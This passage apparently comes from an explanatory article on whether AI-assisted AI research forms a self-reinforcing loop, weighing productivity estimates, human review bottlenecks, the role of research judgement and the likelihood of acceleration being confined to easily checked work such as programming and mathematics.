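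Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. Even if the survey's fourfold gain in output were real, it would be only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have increased output about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. All the inputs are rough, and a fourfold gain in one person's output raises a laboratory's total research effort by less than fourfold, because experiments also need computing.

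A loop below the threshold can still speed up research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, if enough extra work gets done. But, as in automated laboratories, the steps that AI cannot speed up will eventually limit how fast research can go. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

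The dispute is then about how much of AI research needs the kind of judgement that the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up the field without choosing good research questions. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

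Even a self-sustaining loop might mainly improve work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread to other work if agents discovered a way for AI systems to learn from far fewer examples. Cotra's AI lawyer would need this ability. Researchers can partly measure it on quick tasks with automatic scores, but they would need real cases to find out whether it extends to the law.
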